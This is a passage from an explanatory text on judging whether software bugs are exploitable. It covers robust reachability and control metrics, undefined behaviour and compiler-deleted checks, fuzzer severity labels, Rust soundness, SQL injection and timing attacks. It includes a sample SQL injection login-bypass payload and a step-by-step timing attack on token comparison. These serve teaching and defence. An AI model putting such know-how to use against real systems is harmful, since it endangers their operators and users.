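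The order of the quantifiers in ∃*a* ∀*x* means that the attacker must choose an input before learning the secret. Modelling an attacker who can first read the secret, perhaps through another bug, requires a different formula, in which *a* may depend on part of *x*. Girol and colleagues left such attacks out because solvers handle the extra quantifier poorly. Three leading solvers failed to prove within an hour that for every 32-bit number *z* there is an *a* with *a* XOR 1 = *z*, though a programmer can see at once that flipping the last bit of *z* gives *a*.

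The definition is also all-or-nothing. In the canary example, a long overflow makes the program stop at the canary check for every canary except 0x61616161. That one exception in four billion means the stop is not robustly reachable, even though it would be a dependable denial of service on a server. A graded definition would instead measure the proportion of *x* values for which the attacker's input works. When the team tried this on five real vulnerabilities, the faster of two counting tools took on average 350 times as long as the yes-or-no check. *Quantitative Robustness for Vulnerability Assessment*, a 2024 follow-up from BINSEC, addresses this graded definition.

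On 46 test problems that the team had also solved by hand, ordinary symbolic execution gave 16 false alarms, all of them triggers that depended on luck. The best robust method gave none, answering 44 problems correctly and running out of time or memory on the other two. Ordinary symbolic execution would probably have a lower rate of false alarms in everyday use, since none of the real programs in the set produced one, apart from known vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute this to working software being designed to behave the same in any environment.

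One of the known vulnerabilities was in doas, a utility that gives selected users administrator rights. When doas fails to parse a user name in its configuration file, it leaves the old value in the variable that holds the user's number. Plain reachability gave an attack that works only if one particular memory address happens to contain the attacker's group number. The robust search found a configuration file that triggers the flaw every time: one line denies access to user 4, and the next permits a user who does not exist. The 4 from the first line stays in the variable, so user 4 becomes administrator. To find out which honest mistakes would let an attacker in, the researchers used the same formula but labelled the configuration file as the chosen input, although the administrator writes it.

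Another concerned U-Boot, a program that starts embedded devices. U-Boot subtracts 16 from a length in a network packet without checking that the length is at least 16. The robust method proved in about two minutes that an attacker can always cause a copy of more than 4 GB, enough for a denial of service. Serna (2019), in *U-Boot NFS RCE Vulnerabilities (CVE-2019-14192)*, had listed this flaw among 13 that allow remote code execution, a much worse outcome. The proof covers only the outcome the researchers asked about, so it does not contradict him. Comparing outcomes requires knowing all the lengths that an attacker can obtain.

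### Degrees of control

Lacombe and Bardin call this set the domain of control. For a variable *v* at a point *l* in the program,

DoC(*v*, *l*) = { *e* : some input brings the program to *l* with *v* = *e* }.

The attacker has weak control of *v* if the set contains at least two values, and strong control if it equals Dom(*v*), the set of all values that the variable's type allows. For example, a one-byte number that comes straight from the attacker can be anything from 0 to 255, so control is strong. Inside a branch that requires the number to be non-zero, 255 values remain, so control is only weak. Inside a branch that requires it to be zero, only one value remains, so the attacker has no control.

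Most real cases fall between those extremes, so the next step is to count. Quantitative control is

QC = ln |DoC| / ln |Dom|,

where the bars stand for the number of values in a set. It runs from 0, for a single possible value, to 1, for strong control.

Their main example shows why counting is not enough. A program receives a message and a stated length, and the attacker can choose the two independently. The program should strip a 40-byte header and copy the rest into a 256-byte buffer. Slightly simplified, the code is:

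```c
uint64_t size;                     /* no starting value   */
if (input_size <= 256 + 40)
    size = input_size - 40;
memcpy(buf, input + 40, size);     /* buf holds 256 bytes */
```

If the attacker states a length below 40, the subtraction goes below zero and wraps round to the top of the 64-bit range. A stated length of 39 gives 2⁶⁴ − 1, and 0 gives 2⁶⁴ − 40. The program then tries to copy about 18 quintillion bytes and always crashes.

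If the attacker states a length above 296, the test fails and the program never sets `size`. The variable then contains whatever was in that memory before. An earlier function had put the first 8 bytes of the message there and checked that they form a number no greater than 296, so the attacker chooses `size` by choosing those bytes. Any value from 257 to 296 overflows the buffer by between 1 and 40 bytes. The attacker also supplies the overflowing bytes and can use them to replace a return address and take over the program.

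| | Stated length below 40 | Stated length above 296 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the copy | 2⁶⁴ − 40 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 257 to 296 |
| Tagged by taint analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Weak control | Yes | Yes |
| Strong control | No | No |
| Number of possible lengths | 40 | 40 |
| Quantitative control | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Weighted quantitative control | About 0 | 0.084 |

Only the last row separates a certain crash from a possible takeover. Weighted quantitative control gives every value *e* a weight ω(*e*) for how dangerous it is, and divides the total weight of the values the attacker can obtain by the total weight of all values:

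wQC = Σ ω(*e*) over DoC ÷ Σ ω(*e*) over Dom.

For overflows, Lacombe and Bardin use the weight 1/(*y* ln 2), where *y* is the number of bytes past the end of the buffer, so that short overflows count most. Replacing the sums with integrals gives a score of log₂ 41 ÷ 64, or about 0.084, for the overflow of 1 to 40 bytes, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the enormous copy.

To find the domain of control, the tool starts from an input known to trigger the bug and collects the path constraint for that one run. It then narrows down the possible values using a method called Shrink and Split. Suppose a one-byte length can be 3–10 or 50–60. The solver first finds the smallest and largest possible values, which shrinks the range from 0–255 to 3–60. It then looks for an impossible value within that range, such as 20, and splits the range there. Shrinking the two halves gives 3–10 and 50–60, and the solver confirms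 that neither has a gap. The tool took 11 minutes to run the whole set of tests, while the closest earlier method took more than two hours.

### Results on real vulnerabilities

Lacombe and Bardin scored the two overflows above and 13 flaws from real programs, and sorted each into low, medium or high control. They also rated all 15 by hand. The weighted scores matched the manual ratings for all 15 flaws, while the plain counts matched for 7. Published severity scores, available for 12 of the flaws, matched for 6. Lacombe and Bardin chose the weights, set the cut-offs between groups and made the manual ratings themselves, so the perfect match shows that the method can reproduce an expert's judgment, but is weaker evidence that the judgment is right. The method rated Serna's U-Boot flaw high, which is consistent with his view that it was more than a crash.

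The plain count did worst on flaws that let an attacker overwrite a code pointer, a stored address that determines which code runs next. In the audio decoder FAAD2, the attacker's bytes come from a text string and can be anything except zero. That allows nearly every 8-byte value, so the plain count is 0.97 out of 1. But on 64-bit Linux the top two bytes of a valid address in an ordinary program are zero, so the attacker can only cause a crash, and the weighted score is 0. In mjs, a small JavaScript engine, the attacker can obtain only values from 0 to 2⁴⁸ − 1. These are a tiny share of all 8-byte values, but they include every valid address, so the weighted score is 1.

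The disputed human assessment concerns two other flaws in U-Boot, both in the code that reassembles a network packet from fragments. Bidron and Guigo (2022) reported in *Technical Advisory* that CVE-2022-30552 allows only denial of service, but that CVE-2022-30790 lets an attacker write outside the buffer at will. The published severity scores, 5.5 and 7.8 out of 10 respectively, matched this assessment. Lacombe and Bardin found that both flaws have the same domain of control, which consists only of huge copies, and concluded that the assessment of CVE-2022-30790 was a mistake.

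Lacombe and Bardin argue from the code that corrupting U-Boot's list of gaps still to fill gives an attacker no more control over the copy. U-Boot stores the list inside the gaps themselves, so an attacker can corrupt it. But the program uses the list only to decide whether to accept a fragment, and takes the position and length of the copy from the fragment itself. A separate check rejects any fragment that would run past the end of the buffer, unless its length is negative, and a negative length becomes an enormous one when the program copies. Corrupting the list does allow some small writes outside the buffer when the program updates the list. The original assessment had not discussed these writes, which Lacombe and Bardin rated as medium.

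The matching scores alone would not have shown this, because the tool follows a single run and CVE-2022-30552 can occur in the same run as CVE-2022-30790. Lacombe and Bardin's case rests on their reading of the code. NCC Group's updated advisory still describes an arbitrary write, raises the risk rating to 9.6, and refers to proofs of concept. A proof of concept that wrote a chosen value to a chosen address would show that Lacombe and Bardin had missed something.

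They also ran the tool with almost no human help on 26 memory errors from the Magma test suite. It gave low scores to two flaws with published severities of 9.8, because in each the attacker could write only single bytes and could not choose them. It also found one bug with no CVE number that had the same effect, a crash from an invalid read, as three bugs that had one. Nobody had established the right answers for this set, so the test mainly shows that the method runs on large programs.

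### What the definitions leave to people

Once someone has decided which inputs the attacker chooses, a solver can work out reachability, robust reachability, the domain of control and the plain count from program semantics alone, without any information about past attacks. The weighted score also requires a judgment about which values are dangerous. For code pointers, that judgment comes from the rules for memory addresses on Linux, which any systems programmer can look up. For overflows, it comes from knowing what usually lies next to a buffer and what an attacker could do with it, and Lacombe and Bardin say that choosing the weights still takes an expert.

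A tool that examines execution paths separately can underestimate an attacker's control. Suppose a program adds 1 to an uncontrolled number *x* if it is non-zero and subtracts 1 otherwise, and then hits a bug whenever the attacker's number is 0. The attacker can trigger the bug every time, but neither path covers every *x*, so the tool wrongly reports that triggering the bug depends on *x*. When Girol and colleagues had their tool merge such paths, its correct answers rose from 37 to 44 out of 46. However, merging makes the formulas harder to solve, and the tool may still underestimate the attacker's control if it leaves some paths unexplored.

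Ignoring the code that calls a vulnerable function can also make an attacker's control look much greater than it is. Lacombe and Bardin repeated some measurements using only the conditions inside the function. Six of the 12 domains of control hardly changed. The other six grew at least 33,000-fold, and one grew about 94 trillion-fold, because the callers had ruled out most of the values. No flaw changed group, but those with the largest errors were already in the high group and could not move higher. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, includes instructions to check a finding by reading the files that call the function rather than guessing the callers from its declaration. That works for a complete program, but a library's callers may not exist yet, so the triager must again rely on the documented guarantees.

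Some effects never appear as a value that a tool can measure. `strcpy` takes no length argument, so the overflow in `print_label` depends on where the zero byte is in the label, and the tool cannot track limits on the length of a string. An attacker may also send many requests just to influence how the program arranges its memory. The attacker then controls the number of requests, which no variable records. Endless loops may have no value worth scoring either, though robust reachability can handle some of them. In the networking library Mongoose, a robust reachability analysis proved in less than a second that a packet can always make the program read the packet's length as 0, after which the program processes the same packet forever.

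Checking whether an attacker's input reached and controlled the defect required knowing what the code does between the input and the defect, and which inputs the attacker chooses. Ranking one overflow above another also required knowing what lies next to a buffer in memory.

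## Memory errors and undefined behaviour in C and C++

Once an attacker's input reaches a defect, the verdict depends on what the defect does. In C and C++, memory-safety errors are especially likely to give an attacker something new. These are reads or writes outside the memory object a program is entitled to use, or after the program has released that object. Suppose a login program contains these two variables:

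```c
char name[16];
int  is_admin = 0;
```

The program sets `is_admin` to 1 only after someone enters the administrator's password. An ordinary logic error that makes it print the wrong greeting leaves `is_admin` at 0 for everybody else. But if the program copies a 20-character name into `name` without checking its length, and the compiler has placed `is_admin` directly after `name`, the last four characters overwrite `is_admin` with a nonzero value. The program then treats someone who never entered the password as the administrator. No assignment to `is_admin` in the source makes this change, so a reviewer who checked every assignment would not find it. A memory error can put a program in a state that its source does not describe, which a logic error cannot do.

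In 2020 the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, reported that around 70% of their serious security bugs were memory errors. Google's Android team reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025, as developers wrote more new code in languages that prevent most memory errors. A triager cannot tell from these figures how likely a given memory error is to be a vulnerability, which depends on the kind of error and on how the compiler translates the faulty code.

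### What the language standards leave undefined

Behaviour is undefined in C if it results from non-portable or erroneous code, or from erroneous data, and the standard "imposes no requirements" on it, as Svoboda explains in *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper*. The program may crash, continue with a wrong value or appear to work. *General principles*, a chapter of the draft C++ standard, contrasts this with unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. When behaviour is unspecified, the compiler chooses the result from a set that the standard defines where possible.

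Undefined behaviour includes every memory error and much else. CMU SEI's *Undefined Behavior*, part of a set of coding rules, reproduces the C standard's list, in which the second entry is a source file that does not end with a new line, which nobody would call a vulnerability. The list is incomplete because, as Keaton (2018) points out in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C*, any behaviour the standard fails to mention is also undefined, since the standard imposes no requirements on it. For C++, Berne, Doumler and colleagues (2026) have proposed adding a full catalogue to the standard, with wording that takes up nearly 100 pages. The C committee is shortening its list, and by March 2026 it had voted to remove 36 items from the next version of the language, according to Uecker (2026) in *Ghosts and Demons*.

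### What an attacker can gain from each kind of error

**Out-of-bounds read.** The program reads past the end of an object or before its start. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, allowed this kind of read because a length check was missing. The sender stated the message's length in a two-byte field, so the stated length could be as large as 65,535. If a message contained one byte but claimed 65,535, OpenSSL copied that byte and the next 65,534 bytes of memory into its reply. Those bytes could include other users' passwords or the server's private key, and the server kept working normally.

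An out-of-bounds read crashes a program only if it touches addresses that the operating system has not given the program. It may have no effect if the program discards the value. In Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, the severity of a read depends on how much the attacker reads and which process the data comes from. Chrome displays web pages in sandboxed renderer processes, while a separate browser process has the user's full rights. If an attacker who has taken over a renderer can make a controlled read of 16 or more bytes from the browser process, the severity is high. An uncontrolled read of a single byte has low severity in any process.

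An **out-of-bounds write** can change data the program relies on, such as `is_admin`, or a code pointer, such as a return address. It may only cause a crash if it is long enough to reach forbidden addresses, and it may do no harm if it lands in unused space between two objects. Google's *Bugs scoring*, the rules syzbot uses to rank Linux kernel crashes, puts writes above reads because a read can crash the system or leak data but gives an attacker no direct way to run code.

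A **use after free** occurs when a program releases an object but keeps using its old pointer to it. The allocator may have given the same memory to another part of the program, in which case the program treats the new contents as if they were the old object. Suppose the old object held the address of a function to call, and the new contents came from an attacker's message. The program then calls whatever address the attacker's bytes specify. If nothing has reused the memory, the program may read the old values and continue normally. An attacker also gains little if they cannot influence the new contents.

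A defence can make a use-after-free an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. Chrome's MiraclePtr, for example, prevents freed memory from being reused while certain pointers still refer to it. Under Chromium's rules, a use-after-free that MiraclePtr covers is not a security issue and goes to the ordinary engineering team, even though the mistake in the source code is the same with or without the protection.

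An **uninitialised read** happens when a program reads a variable before giving it a value, and so gets whatever earlier code left in that memory. If the program sends the value out, it may leak a secret. An attacker who supplied the leftover data controls the value, as in Lacombe and Bardin's example of a copy whose length came from an earlier message. Harmless leftover data may only cause a wrong result or a crash. Even without passwords, a leak can help an attacker, because leaked kernel addresses can defeat the random placement of the kernel in memory. Google therefore ranks leaks of kernel memory above bugs that only stop the machine.

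**Null-pointer access.** A null pointer contains the address 0 and means "no object". Programs normally cannot read or write the page (block of addresses) that starts at zero, as O'Reilly's *NULL Pointer Dereferences* explains, so an access there causes a crash. If the program reads a field 24 bytes into the missing object, it tries address 24, which is on the same page. But if an attacker controls this offset, for example through an array index, the access may reach memory that belongs to the program. Chromium excludes null-pointer bugs from its security bugs only when the offset is consistent and fixed. It also does not normally count denial of service as a security bug. This is reasonable when a web page crashes its own renderer, but would not be for a server that any stranger can stop.

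People still dispute whether some of these crashes are vulnerabilities. In January 2026 Jacob Bachmeyer called one in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges letters on a page, a "legitimate bug but bogus CVE". The null pointer appeared only if the program ran out of memory, so an attacker would first have needed to use up the memory or take control of the allocator. Lefevre (2026), in *Null Pointer Dereference in HarfBuzz*, replied that accessing a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C. This means that a crash is not guaranteed, but it does not answer Bachmeyer's question about who could trigger the bug.

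### How a compiler can delete a security check

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and its optimiser removes work that cannot affect the result. Since the standard places no requirements on a program that triggers undefined behaviour, the optimiser only has to preserve the results of runs that do not trigger it. It can therefore remove some of the programmer's safety checks.

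In the following code, `buf` holds 4,096 bytes, and earlier code has already rejected negative lengths:

```c
int total = len + 100;          /* add room for a header */
if (total < len)  return -1;    /* the sum wrapped round */
if (total > 4096) return -1;    /* too long for buf      */
memcpy(buf + 100, msg, len);
```

The largest value of a 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647. If an attacker sends a length of 2,147,483,600, the true total is 2,147,483,700, which does not fit. On most processors it wraps round to

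2,147,483,700 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,147,483,596.

The programmer expected this and included a test for wrapping, which should reject the message because a negative `total` is less than `len`. But signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the standard allows any result when the sum overflows. When it doesn't overflow, `total` is 100 more than `len` and the test is false. The compiler may therefore treat the test as always false and delete it. If it does, the size test compares −2,147,483,596 with 4,096 and accepts the message, and the program tries to copy about 2 GB into a 4 KB buffer.

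The compiler might instead rewrite the size test as `len > 3996`, which gives the same answer whenever the sum does not overflow. That version rejects the message. The standard allows both translations, so reading the source is not enough to tell whether this program is safe. A programmer can avoid the problem by writing `len > 4096 - 100`, since that subtraction cannot overflow.

The best-known case is CVE-2009-1897, in the Linux driver for TUN, a kind of virtual network device. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, reduce it to a few lines:

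```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;      /* reads a field of tun  */
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;             /* stops if tun is null  */
/* then writes to an address based on tun */
```

The programmer mistakenly put the read from `tun` before the check for null. Without the optimisation, this would be a mild bug. The kernel normally forbids access to page zero, so reading from a null `tun` stops the current process. If a user has made page zero accessible, the read succeeds, but the check that follows catches the null pointer and the function returns an error.

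The compiler GCC removed that check because reading through a null pointer is undefined. In any run that the standard covers, `tun` must therefore be non-null by the second line, and the check can never succeed. With the check gone, if a user had made page zero accessible, the kernel could continue past that point and write to an address based on the null pointer. An ordinary user could use this to gain the administrator's rights.

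MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) describes the flaw in the TUN driver as applying when the kernel is compiled without `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, a GCC option that preserves null pointer checks. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, argued that the missing option should have had its own CVE because TUN was not the only code at risk. Replying to him in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, Sabin (2009) asked why GCC did not at least warn programmers when it found a null check useless. Spengler had a point, because reordering two lines repairs only one driver, while the option protects every function in the kernel that has the same mistake. Whether the mistake in the TUN driver was a vulnerability or an ordinary bug therefore depended on how someone compiled it.

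### How often compilers delete checks

Wang and colleagues call code unstable if a compiler may change what it does only because C leaves some behaviour undefined. To find such code, they built a tool called Stack, which uses a solver much as symbolic execution does. Stack first removes everything that no input can reach. It then adds the assumption that the program never triggers undefined behaviour, and looks for code that has now become unreachable. For an input *x* and a piece of code *e*, it reports *e* if

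- some *x* reaches *e*, but
- no *x* reaches *e* without triggering undefined behaviour along the way.

In the TUN driver, the program reaches `return POLLERR` only if `tun` is null. By then it has already read from `tun`, and that read is defined only if `tun` is not null. No value satisfies both conditions, so Stack reports the return statement. A second method looks for expressions that can be simplified by assuming there is no undefined behaviour, such as `total < len`, which becomes false. Stack misses some cases because it examines one function at a time and abandons any solver query that takes more than five seconds. It found seven of ten known examples from real systems.

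The researchers also tried six unstable checks on 12 compilers. One was the overflow test `x + 100 < x`, and another was a null check after the program had already used the pointer. Successive versions of GCC deleted more of the six:

| GCC version | Released | Checks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.95.3 | 2001 | 1 |
| 3.4.6 | 2006 | 2 |
| 4.2.1 | 2007 | 3 |
| 4.8.1 | 2013 | 5 |

Most of the deletions happened at the optimisation level developers normally use for released software. A check can work for years and then disappear when somebody upgrades the compiler. The researchers use the term "time bomb" for unstable code that none of the compilers they tried breaks yet.

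Between July 2012 and March 2013 the team ran Stack on widely used systems, and the developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. Null pointers accounted for 44 of them, pointer overflows for 29, and signed overflows and oversized shifts for 23 each. The Linux kernel had 32 of the 160. When the team ran Stack on the Debian distribution, it produced unconfirmed reports of unstable code in 3,471 of 8,575 packages containing C or C++, or 40%.

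Far fewer of the findings were known vulnerabilities. In Kerberos, a system for logging in over a network, the developers fixed all 11 reported bugs and asked for a CVE number for one, which an attacker could exploit remotely. Stack reported 68 problems in the Postgres database, and the developers fixed nine after the researchers showed that these could crash the server. Of the rest, 29 were checks that some of the tested compilers deleted, 26 were time bombs, and four were redundant checks that did no harm.

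One of the Postgres crashes came from dividing −2⁶³ by −1. The answer, 2⁶³, is one more than the largest 64-bit signed integer. The developers had put their overflow check after the division, expecting the answer to wrap round. On 64-bit x86 processors, the division instruction stops the program, so anyone allowed to send the database a query could shut it down. The developers had tested this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues think the developers had used a 32-bit processor, where a library routine does the division and the answer wraps round.

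### Labelling crashes by their type

Fuzzers feed programs huge numbers of generated inputs and can produce more crashes than people can investigate. Google's ClusterFuzz therefore assigns each crash a severity automatically. It runs programs with memory sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer, which report the kind of illegal access that occurred. The ClusterFuzz glossary lists buffer overflows, uses after free, double frees (releasing the same memory twice) and bad casts (treating an object as the wrong type) among the crashes that may be security vulnerabilities. Its list of other crashes includes null-pointer accesses, timeouts, failed assertions, running out of memory and stack overflows, in which too many nested function calls use up the stack. A stack *buffer* overflow, in which the program writes past a local array such as `line` in `print_label`, is on the security list.

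For Chrome, ClusterFuzz's severity rating also depends on where the crash happened. Taylor (2019) tells Chrome's developers that a use-after-free is normally high severity but is critical in the browser process, where no sandbox limits the damage. The report developers receive gives the type of error, whether the access was a read or a write, and a recommended severity. Chromium's sample report, for example, describes an out-of-bounds heap read rated medium.

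Such rules overstate some bugs. *Thousands of vulnerabilities, almost no CVEs*, an exchange that included Friesenhahn (2019), uses the example of a one-byte over-read. This is unlikely to cause any harm, but OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, still labels it a heap overflow. Alexander Potapenko replied that the reports include enough detail, such as the size and direction of the access, for a finer score. A one-byte write deserves more caution. OSS-Fuzz's *OSV-2025-7* (2025) rates one in the web framework oatpp as high severity, and Taylor defends the general practice, arguing that attackers have turned a one-byte overflow into code execution.

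A crash may also depend on how the fuzzer calls the code. Several CVE entries for dnsmasq, a small server that looks up internet names, describe heap overflows in functions called from fuzzing code, such as `FuzzResizePacket`. Some have severity scores of 9.8 out of 10, according to releasealert.dev, but the vendor says that to the best of its knowledge they are not real vulnerabilities. One contributor disagreed about `FuzzResizePacket` and said the code needed a security patch. A crash label doesn't show who is right, because the fuzzer may have given the function input that the full program never would.

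The same rules understate other bugs. The TUN flaw was a null-pointer access, which ClusterFuzz does not list as a security type, yet it gave ordinary users administrator rights. In its kernel rules, by contrast, Google puts null-pointer bugs at the bottom of the high-priority bugs, because attackers may be able to exploit them but the probability is unclear. Google asks for careful evaluation of crashes caused by other undefined behaviour, since an integer overflow can be critical if it lets an attacker past a security check.

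The makers of these tools don't agree on the ranking either. Code Intelligence's *List of possible Findings*, from another supplier of fuzzing software, gives running out of memory a severity of 9.0 and use-after-return (reading a local variable after its function has finished) a severity of 4.0. ClusterFuzz lists use-after-return as a security issue but not running out of memory. The labels are useful for deciding which crash to look at first, but according to Google's rules, "Until triaged we don't really know the bug impact".

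Labelling by type also works less well outside C and C++. OSS-Fuzz does not rank bugs in projects written in other languages, and its *Bug fixing guidance* tells their maintainers to judge each bug against their own threat model.

### Soundness bugs in Rust

Rust is a language designed to do the same jobs as C and C++ without the memory errors. Its compiler rejects code that might misuse memory, unless the programmer puts the risky operation in a block marked `unsafe` and takes responsibility for it. Code outside such blocks is called safe code, and it should never be able to cause undefined behaviour. A library has a soundness bug if safe code can cause undefined behaviour by calling it. This function has one:

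```rust
pub fn first_byte(data: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(0) }
}
```

The function returns the first byte of a list without checking that the list isn't empty. A caller who passes an empty list therefore reads outside it, even though the caller wrote no unsafe code and the compiler reports no problem.

In C, the documentation could require a non-empty list, and a caller who passed an empty one would be at fault, just as `print_label` is at fault for how it calls `strcpy`. Rust programmers can also make callers responsible by marking the whole function `unsafe`, which warns them that they must meet its conditions. A function without that mark must not cause undefined behaviour for any caller the compiler accepts.

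People can therefore report a soundness bug before anyone has identified a possible attacker, or even a program that passes an empty list. RustSec, a community database of security advisories for Rust packages, puts such reports in an informational category called "unsound". Keeping them separate from vulnerabilities makes sense, since the empty list may never come from an untrusted source. The reports also let developers who use the library fix the problem before somebody connects it to a network.

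### What language manuals and compiler documentation teach

A programmer can learn from the C standard which operations are undefined, and from compiler documentation which options change the consequences. GCC's `-fwrapv`, for example, makes signed overflow wrap round. Ordinary computer science courses also cover deleted checks. A 2015 lecture at the University of Washington does so, and recommends *What every C programmer should know about undefined behavior* by Chris Lattner, who started the compiler project LLVM. To work out what a stray write might change, the programmer also needs to know how programs arrange their memory. The C standard mostly leaves this open, but courses on operating systems and compilers teach it.

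These sources are less helpful on how seriously to take a small error. Anyone who knows what programs keep in memory can see why a write is usually worse than a read. It is much harder to see that a single stray byte can be enough to take over a program, and Taylor believes it because attackers have done it. Google likewise ranks kernel bugs by which kinds have had more impact in the past. Judging the TUN flaw took some knowledge of how systems work and some knowledge of past attacks. A programmer who knew how GCC treated null checks, and that an ordinary operating-system call could make page zero accessible, might still have assumed that a null pointer could only cause a crash.

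## Flaws that break a security rule while the program works as written

A program can break a security rule while doing what its source code describes, with no memory error or undefined behaviour. Nothing crashes, and its feature tests pass. Such a flaw is called a logic vulnerability. A triager who knows exactly what the code does can still miss it, because the rule it breaks may not be written in the code.

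### Reading somebody else's invoice

Suppose a web shop shows customers their invoices with this Python function:

```python
def show_invoice(request):
    user = require_login(request)
    invoice = find_invoice(request.params["number"])
    return render(invoice)
```

The function checks that the visitor is logged in, looks up the invoice number in the request and returns the page. A customer who opens invoice 1041 can change the number in the address bar to 1042 and read the next customer's name, address and purchases, because the function never compares `user` with the invoice's owner. The shop's tests log in as a customer and request that customer's own invoice, so they pass.

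The broken rule is that customers may read only their own invoices. It may be written in a requirements document or a privacy policy. Other parts of the code may also reflect it, for instance if the order-history page lists only the visitor's own orders. A careful coder without security training could probably infer the rule from the login, the owner stored with each invoice and a general idea of what an invoice is.

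The details of a security rule are harder to infer. An accountant may need to read invoices for a colleague's orders, and a public register might use nearly the same code to show any filing to any member. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat security as a requirement that comes from a system's social context, since organisations have different needs. They propose finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system and then proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. A triager could learn from the shop's manager whether the accountant may see the invoice, but not from a history of past attacks.

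### Data that a database reads as commands

Many web applications ask a database for information by building a query in the language SQL. Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), give a login check that joins fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. Slightly shortened, it is:

```java
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='" + name
      + "' AND password='" + password + "'";
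```

A visitor who enters `badguy` as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password produces this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM accounts
WHERE name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

In this SQL injection attack, the quotation mark at the start of the password ends the text string the programmer opened, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. SQL applies AND before OR, so an account matches if its name and password are right or if 'a' equals 'a'. Every account therefore matches, and the visitor gets past the login.

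Here the rule is that visitors supply values and the programmer supplies commands. The code is good evidence of this rule, because the programmer put quotation marks around the place where the password goes. Su and Wassermann treat the fixed parts of a query as the specification because programmers rarely write a formal one. The only other knowledge needed to apply the rule is SQL's grammar, which is in any SQL manual.

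A coder may encounter this flaw as an ordinary bug. If a customer called O'Brian tries to log in, the apostrophe ends the text after the "O", and the database rejects the query. But fixing the bug may leave the vulnerability in place. In another of Su and Wassermann's examples, a shop doubles every quotation mark in the input, which is how SQL represents an apostrophe inside text. The query also includes a card type, which is a number and so has no quotation marks around it. A visitor who sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type gets every stored card number. Customers who pick a type from the menu never trigger the flaw, so the coder has to consider what someone could send without using the menu.

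Su and Wassermann define injection by the query's parse tree, the structure a database builds to work out which words belong together. An input is acceptable if some node of the tree covers exactly that input. The input `2` passes because it forms a complete number. In `2 OR 1=1`, the 2 belongs to the comparison `cardtype=2`, while `1=1` is on the other side of the OR, so no node covers exactly that input. Their tool, SQLCheck, marks where each input begins and ends, much as taint analysis tags data, and checks the finished query. In their tests, it made no mistakes and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

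*Defining Code-injection Attacks* (Ray and Ligatti, 2012) showed that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless programs. If an application inserts a PIN without quotation marks, an attacker can send `exit()` and make the database run a function the attacker chose. The definition misses this attack because one node covers the complete function call. An engineer can tell SQLCheck to forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that engineers would know everything to forbid. The definition also flags a harmless application that joins a file name and an extension into one piece of text, because neither input fills a node by itself.

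Ray and Ligatti instead count an injection whenever any part of an untrusted input ends up outside a closed value, meaning data, such as a number or a piece of text, with nothing left to compute. This definition handles all the examples above, and it follows from the meaning of the query language, without any list of known attacks. The definition still depends on a decision about what users may do. Su and Wassermann mention that Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets people save conditions for searching bug reports. A saved condition that is always true only brings up more reports, yet it would count as an injection if Bugzilla treated the people who save conditions as untrusted.

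### A comparison that stops at the first wrong byte

A server may give each logged-in user a secret token, which the user's browser sends back with every request. This C function checks a 16-byte token:

```c
int token_ok(const uint8_t *sent, const uint8_t *real)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        if (sent[i] != real[i])
            return 0;               /* stop: wrong token */
    return 1;
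}
```

The function gives the right answer for every pair of tokens, but it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes match, because the loop stops at the first mismatch.

Suppose an attacker could time each check perfectly. They would try all 256 values for the first byte and keep the one that took longest, then do the same for the next byte. When they reached the last byte, the server would accept the right value. They would need at most

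16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses,

whereas an attacker who learned only "right" or "wrong" might need up to 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

MITRE's *TID-330* gives the same figure of 4,096 tries for the Xbox 360, which compared a 16-byte value in this way when it started up. On average, an attacker would need about half as many. A correct byte changed the timing by about 2,200 microseconds, which is easy to measure. Over a network, the difference is much smaller and delays vary, so the attacker has to repeat each guess. In an essay on timing attacks, Hale estimates about 5 million requests for a 20-byte value, roughly a thousand for each of the 20 × 256 guesses. At ten requests a second, that takes less than a week.

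People don't need security training to know the rule that outsiders must not learn the token, but neither the code nor the specification of a comparison indicates that its running time might reveal the token. Programmers with more security knowledge than most have missed this. Keyczar was a Google library meant to spare other programmers from working with cryptographic algorithms directly. Lawson (2009) reported in *Security advisory* that its Python and Java versions both used an ordinary comparison to check HMACs, which are short codes computed from a message and a secret key to prove that the message came from someone who has the key.

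In Keyczar, the programmer also had to recognise what was secret. An HMAC sent with a genuine message can be public, but the correct HMAC for a message of the attacker's choosing is as sensitive as the key, because it lets the attacker pass off a forged message as genuine. This "may be non-intuitive", according to the advisory quoted in Inklings' *Timing attack in Google Keyczar library*. Willison, in *Timing attack in Google Keyczar library*, wrote that he had to fix the same problem in code proposed for the web framework Django. The following year, *Widespread Timing Vulnerabilities in OpenID implementations* reported it in software that lets people use one account to log in to many sites.

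The usual repair is to compare every byte, whatever the result so far:

```c
uint8_t diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    diff |= sent[i] ^ real[i];      /* nonzero if any differ */
return diff == 0;
```

The operator `^` gives 0 for two equal bytes, and `|=` keeps any difference. The loop always runs 16 times. But according to the OpenID advisory, some rewrites still contain a branch that depends on the secret data.

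### Rules that one run can break

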